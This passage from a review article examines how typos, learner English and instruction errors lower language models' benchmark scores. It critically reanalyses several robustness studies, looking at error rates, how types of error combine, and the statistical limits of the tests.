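The weakness of the average loss is that it depends on the error profile and can hide how unevenly mistakes affect users. A loss of 2% might fall almost entirely on one group. Counting every wrong answer as 1 also treats a wrong medicine dose like a wrong quiz answer. Testers can fix this by letting ℓ measure how serious each mistake is. If ordinary mistakes count as 1 and occur in 2% of messages, they contribute 0.02 to the average loss. A mistake 1,000 times as serious that occurs in 1 message in 10,000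 contributes 0.1, five times as much. A test too small to include this rare failure will badly underestimate the average loss.

For this reason, it often makes sense to combine adversarial search with a human error profile. The search can find changes that make a model fail, and the error profile can show how likely people are to make them. In the 100-typo example, a complete search would find both harmful typos, and the sum of their probabilities under the error profile would be the exact failure rate for a writer who makes one typo. If the search found only one, and it made up 3% of people's typos in that sentence, the failure rate would be at least 3%.

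Those probabilities are hard to estimate because most corpora contain few or no examples of a particular typo in a particular word. A generator's rules can supply an estimate, as MulTypo's did for "instrcutions" (about 1 in 240). But the estimate is only as accurate as the rules, and an error in the rules matters much more for one specific typo than for an average over thousands.

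## What the tests have found about language models

At error rates close to human ones, typos lower most tested models' scores by a few points. The broadest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who used their typo generator, MulTypo, to test 18 open-weight models from three families on five kinds of task in 12 languages. The table covers the nine models with extra training in following instructions, at a typo rate of 10% of words. The percentages show the share of its clean score that each model lost. The points in brackets are calculated from the published averages.

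| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models are somewhat more robust. For Gemma and OLMo, the percentage losses support this, but the losses in points don't. The largest Gemma model loses about as many points as the smallest, and its percentage loss is lower mainly because its clean score is about 61, compared with 24 for the smallest. Small models also get some answers right by guessing, and typos don't reduce those because a guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time either way.

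### How the tested rates compare with human ones

A typo rate of 10% is high but believable for some writers. It is close to the upper estimate for phone typists (11% of five-letter words) but roughly ten times the spelling error rate in the FCE exam answers.

MulTypo's other two typo rates, 40% and 70%, are far above human rates. Results at these rates can show which models fail first as typos increase, but not how much users' own typos reduce performance.

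A model's scores at high typo rates aren't a reliable guide to its scores at lower rates. With MulTypo's typos, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 76.6 on reading at a typo rate of 10%, 64.9 at 40% and 61.9 at 70%. A straight line through the two higher rates would give about 68 at 10%, almost 9 points too low. On general knowledge, the same model lost about 6 points between 10% and 40% and about 6 more between 40% and 70%, so a straight line fits that task well.

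If losses are proportional to the typo rate for rates below 10%, the nine models would lose between 0.3 and 0.8 points at a rate of 2%. Losses this small are hard to detect. For example, a model that loses 15 correct answers and gains 10 on a test of 1,000 questions has a net loss of 0.5 points, with a standard error also of about 0.5 points.

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) added errors to 10, 30 or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions, so only its lowest rate is near the human range. It tested mistyped, doubled and missing letters separately on small open-weight models (up to 14 billion parameters). On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, accuracy generally fell as the error rate rose, and Phi-3.5-mini lost the most (10.6% with mistyped letters). On the harder MMLU-Pro, two small Gemma models did slightly better with typos than without. Results on GPQA, which has graduate-level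 science questions, showed no clear pattern.

Kodavali and Singh suggest that the difficulty of GPQA outweighs the effect of the typos. A simpler explanation is that small models answer few of these questions correctly except by luck, so typos can't lower their scores much. Phi models may be more sensitive to typos because their training data was largely synthetic and filtered, as the paper proposes, but nobody has tested this by training the same model on messier text.

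The paper also reports that the clean and altered questions have statistically indistinguishable word frequencies. This doesn't show that the typos are realistic, because the paper compares the altered questions with clean ones, not with human errors.

### Differences between tasks and languages

Typos hurt some tasks much more than others. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, at a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models' scores barely changed on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from just over 50 to about 45 on reading questions. At a 70% rate, their scores on school mathematics fell from about 40 to 27, even though MulTypo doesn't alter numbers.

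Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that typos disrupt reasoning more than simple classification. That is plausible, since a solution with several steps can go wrong at any of them. But XNLI has three possible answers, so a model that scores around 50% can lose only about 17 points before it does no better than guessing. The comparison probably makes models look more robust on XNLI than they are.

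Accuracy also generally fell as the typo rate rose on a harder test of 60 competition mathematics problems in each of five languages. But with only 60 problems per language, each answer is worth 1.7 points, so the test is too small to measure a loss of 2 or 3 points.

The differences between languages are larger than those between model sizes. This table shows the relative loss at a typo rate of 10%, and a minus sign means that the score rose:

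| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Typos are unlikely to have helped Gemma with English, so its gain of about one point gives a rough idea of how much these averages vary by chance. Differences of two or three percentage points between languages therefore mean little. The large losses in Hindi, and in Bengali for two of the model families, are harder to explain by chance.

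Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better in languages with plenty of training data and the Latin alphabet. Greek doesn't fit this well, because it has its own alphabet but its losses are close to those of German and French. Russian has plenty of data and does badly in two model families but not in the third. English doesn't always have the smallest losses either, since four of the other seven languages lose less with Qwen.

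Two common ways of improving models, instruction tuning and showing them more worked examples, didn't close the gap between scores with and without typos. Instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base versions but often lost at least as many points to typos. In mathematics, for example, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 at the 40% typo rate. More worked examples raised Gemma's and Qwen's scores by about the same amount with and without typos.

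### Does the mix matter, or only the amount?

All of these tests used only typos. That is a serious omission if the mix of error types matters a lot, but the evidence on this seems to conflict.

Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of error matters far more than the types. They tested systems for grammatical analysis, name-finding and translation on text with errors in up to 30% of tokens. Relative performance fell roughly linearly as errors increased, and at similar rates for different groups of writers, even though the groups make different kinds of errors.

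But their results differ greatly by type of error. Putting a whole English test into lower case cut the name-finder's score from 91.7 to 49.0, because it relied on capital letters to recognise names. In German, where all nouns have capitals, the score fell only from 82.7 to 73.6. Stripping every diacritic from Czech text lowered the translation system's score by about 10 BLEU points. Punctuation errors consistently made translation and reading worse.

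Both findings can be right, because whole groups of writers differ less in their error mix than single error types differ in their effects. Suppose that the most harmful type costs 5 right answers per 100 errors and the least harmful costs 1. If two groups' mixes are a distance *D* apart (the share of errors that would have to change type for the mixes to match), their average harm per error can differ by at most

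*D* × (5 − 1).

*D* was 0.25 between FCE and NUCLE, so the difference could be at most 1 answer per 100 errors. Error rates vary much more. Czech learners, for example, make errors almost four times as often as native Czech students.

So a tester who borrows the error mix of a roughly similar group usually makes a smaller mistake than one who gets the error rate badly wrong. But testing only one type of error can still mislead, because *D* between a typo-only test and learners' writing can be close to 1, and the average harm could then be off by nearly 4 answers per 100 errors. In the tests by Marcuzzi and colleagues, for instance, preposition errors raised one bias score over four times as much as determiner errors did at the same rate. The calculation assumes that each error does the same damage whatever other errors surround it, but their results for mixtures cast doubt on that.

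Some evidence suggests that the type of typo matters as well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, models' average accuracy in one set of results ranged from 37.4% to 42.6% across conditions. That difference reflects the type of typo only if the conditions contain similar amounts of error.

### Errors in the instructions

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, found clear differences between error types. They put errors into the instruction, such as "Tranzlate dhiss" for "Translate this", and left the text to be translated clean. Another error type, phrasal simplification, might begin "Make this text in" and then name the language. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 500 passages in each of three language pairs, starting from four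 differently worded instructions.

Schmidtová and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar in meaning each altered instruction was to the original, because counting errors wouldn't allow a fair comparison between a misspelled word and a reworded phrase. They then calculated the correlation between this similarity and the quality of the translation. A correlation of 1 means that quality falls in a perfectly straight line as similarity falls, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

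| Errors in the instruction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Random letter replacements | 0.77 |
| Misspellings that follow the sound | 0.75 |
| Informal wording with spelling errors | 0.65 |
| Common spelling errors and random typos | 0.49 |
| Learners' phrasing with spelling errors | 0.44 |
| Informal wording | 0.44 |
| Learners' phrasing | 0.18 |

They conclude that spelling errors make translations significantly worse, while simplified phrasing has little effect. With one of the four instructions, simplified phrasing was even associated with better translations.

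The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because a correlation doesn't measure how far quality falls. A drop of only half a point can produce a correlation of 0.9 if it is very regular. Correlations also tend to be higher when the errors cover a wider range. Random replacement was tested up to the point where every letter was replaced, common spelling errors only up to a probability of 0.4, and phrasing at only two levels. Random letters may well harm quality more than human misspellings do, but part of the difference in correlation could come from the wider range.

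The choice of instruction mattered more than most of the realistic errors. For common spelling errors, the correlation was 0.71 with one instruction and −0.01 with another. A generally poor instruction without errors could do worse than a good one with a few. *LANTERN* reports a similar result for multiple-choice tests. On most benchmarks, replacing the right option with "None of these" hurt accuracy more than any other change to the questions or options. A small robustness gap is therefore weak evidence that a model copes well with the many other ways users depart from a benchmark's wording.

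Errors in the instruction mostly damaged the format of the output. Models added remarks such as "here is your translation", repeated the source sentence or answered in the wrong language, but the translations changed little. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, since its lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Models often translated correctly even when random letters had made the instruction unreadable, because the names of the two languages and the source text remained intact and were usually enough to work out the task.

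This explains much of the apparent conflict with Náplava and colleagues, who tested errors in the text that the system had to analyse or translate. If a misspelling hides a word in that text, the system may have no other way to recover it. But an instruction to translate is largely redundant, so the model can still understand it with many of the words missing.

The two papers also measure the amount of error differently. Náplava and colleagues count changed tokens, while the other paper scores similarity in meaning. Rewording an instruction can change most of its tokens, a large error by the first measure, but hardly affects the similarity score if the meaning stays the same. Because a measure based on meaning already includes part of what makes one type of error more harmful than another, testers who compare types should report the number of changed tokens as well as any similarity score.

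### Learner English and typos together

Second-language writers make typos too, and in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of learner English and typos add up. They made four versions of each question: clean, with typos, in learner English, and with both. They used MulTypo to add typos at rates of 10, 40 and 70%, and Trans-EnV, the rewriting system described earlier, to produce the learner English. They covered eight first languages but only the lowest level of proficiency, which they chose partly to make the losses as visible as possible.

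Their measure of interaction is

δ = (loss from learner English + loss from typos) − loss from both.

If δ is 0, the effects add up exactly. A positive δ means the two together do less harm than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative δ means they do more.

Here are the accuracies on MMLU, with the learner-English results averaged over the eight first languages:

| Model | Clean | Typos, 10% | Typos, 70% | Learner English | Both, 10% | Both, 70% |
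|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 69.8 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 55.6 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 58.7 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 42.2 |

At 70%, Llama loses 20.6 points with learner English and 19.1 with typos. These losses add up to 39.7 points, but Llama loses only 27.0 when the two are combined, so δ is the difference, 12.7 points.

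One reason to expect a positive δ is that a model can lose each right answer only once. If learner English makes a model lose 20% of its right answers and typos independently make it lose 10%, the two together make it lose 28%, because 2% would be lost with either one alone. The overlap is larger if both kinds of error affect the same difficult questions. Liu and colleagues describe Llama's result as saturation, meaning that further errors have little effect once accuracy has dropped far enough.

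The size of that effect is open to doubt, however. Llama's clean score is the same as Qwen's, 69.2. A 10% typo rate lowers Llama's score by 10.5 points in standard English but only about 1 point in learner English, while for the other three models the two drops are within 1.5 points of each other. Llama may in fact be this sensitive, or its clean score may be wrong. Any mistake in the clean score changes δ by the same amount. If the true score were about 60, δ at the 70% rate would be around 3 points instead of nearly 13.

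The result for ChatGPT-5.2 also needs checking. Liu and colleagues report an average δ of about 11 points on MMLU, but the accuracies they print give almost exactly 0. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the printed accuracies match the reported values of about 1.3 and 0.4 points. So the effects on MMLU are additive or nearly additive for three of the four models. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the average δ was also close to 0.

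Tasks with open-ended answers gave less consistent results. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded the models' replies in conversations, the combined effect of the two kinds of error was worse than the sum of their separate effects for ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, but better for Qwen. A reply can get gradually worse rather than just change from right to wrong, so the fact that a model can lose each answer only once doesn't limit the damage in the same way. Each kind of error might also remove clues that help the model cope with the other. For example, bad grammar could make a misspelled word harder to guess. Liu and colleagues didn't test these explanations, and some of the variation may come from the grader or from randomness in the replies.

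The effect of typos alone depended heavily on the task. With a typo rate of 70%, ChatGPT-5.2's win rate against a reference answer on AlpacaFarm fell only from 92.2% to 91.4%. On IFEval, which checks whether replies follow exact instructions, its score fell from 78.4% to 52.9%. Some IFEval instructions require particular words or numbers, so a model may fail because a typo obscured what the user wanted.

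Learner English lowered scores much more than typos did on the multiple-choice and mathematics tests. On GSM8K, all four models dropped by around 20 points, which seems too much to come from learners' errors alone. Human checks of Trans-EnV suggested that about 30% of its questions might contain at least one change of meaning, which can make a question impossible to answer correctly. Invalid questions would also explain why strong and weak models lose similar amounts, since no model can recover missing information.

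The same problem affects the comparison of first languages. Scores consistently fell least on questions rewritten in the style of French speakers, while the drops for the Arabic and Spanish styles were among the largest. Models may handle some groups' English less well, but Trans-EnV may also damage more questions for some groups than for others.

### Training at the measured rate

If the amount of error matters so much, measuring it should help developers as well as testers. For each of their four groups of Czech writers, Náplava and colleagues trained a Czech grammatical analyser on text with different amounts of generated error, then tested it at that group's measured error rate. For all four groups, the analyser did best when the error rate in training was close to the measured rate.

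This is good evidence that an estimated rate is more useful than an arbitrary one. A system trained on too few errors handles them poorly, while one trained on too many probably learns less from ordinary text. But KaziText generated the errors for both training and testing, so the result mainly shows that training and test errors should match. It can't show that the corpus rate is right for a particular service. The translation test on real users' sentences avoids this problem, but it didn't compare different training rates.

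The error rate can also help a developer decide whether to adapt a system to errors. Náplava and colleagues compared an unadapted system with one trained on errors and one that corrected the text first. The unadapted system was best on clean text, but the other two overtook it at a fairly low error rate, at most about 5% of tokens. Adaptation might therefore make little difference or even do slight harm for writers like the native English students, whose error rate was 4.7%, but it clearly helped for the Czech learners.

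Correcting the text first worked better for grammatical analysis and name-finding, which had little training data, while training with errors worked better for translation, which had a lot. These systems date from 2021 or earlier, and the 5% threshold may be quite different for a large language model that has already seen many misspellings in its training data.

### Recent commercial models and higher-stakes uses

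The few results for the strongest recent models are inconsistent. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT-5.2 lost 0.8 points on MMLU at a typo rate of 10%. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports much larger losses for GPT-5.4. Keyboard errors at a rate of 0.1 lowered the average accuracy of its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, by 14.7 points. This was the largest drop among the commercial configurations tested, even though the standard and thinking modes were about equally accurate on clean text. Accuracy again fell most on school mathematics.

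The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage from errors. This could be true because a misread word at the start can cause mistakes in every later step. But the sample size was only 100, so differences of several points between results with and without reasoning could easily be due to chance.

The two sets of results probably don't reflect the same amount of error. The strongest models in Liu and colleagues' study lost only 5 to 7 points on school mathematics with MulTypo's typos at 70%, so it would be surprising if a later model lost twice as much at a rate of 10% measured the same way. The two rates may use different units. If 10% of characters were wrong, about 41% of five-letter words would contain an error. Running both generators on the same model and questions, and counting the damaged words, would settle this.

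There is even less evidence on uses where a wrong answer could do serious harm. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) looks at legal questions from people who don't have a lawyer. It tested three models with a typo in every second, third or fourth word, and all three got worse, though by different amounts. The differences may be large enough to change which model ranks first, which would matter to anyone choosing a model for a legal help service. But even the lowest typo rate tested, 25% of words, is more than twice the estimated rate for phone typists.

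Typos can also affect people who never use the model themselves. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' short science answers before and after adding errors to them. Typos measurably lowered the model's agreement with the reference grades. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it most, but some replacements changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so lower marks may have been justified. The drop from typos is more worrying because a student who understood the science could lose marks for poor typing.

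*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) argues that language models handle patients' typos better than earlier systems did, but still need careful prompts and additional medical knowledge. This is a general expectation, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how many correct answers a current model would lose when patients misspell their symptoms or medicines. The hospital also can't assume that this loss would be small because average losses on school mathematics or general knowledge are small.
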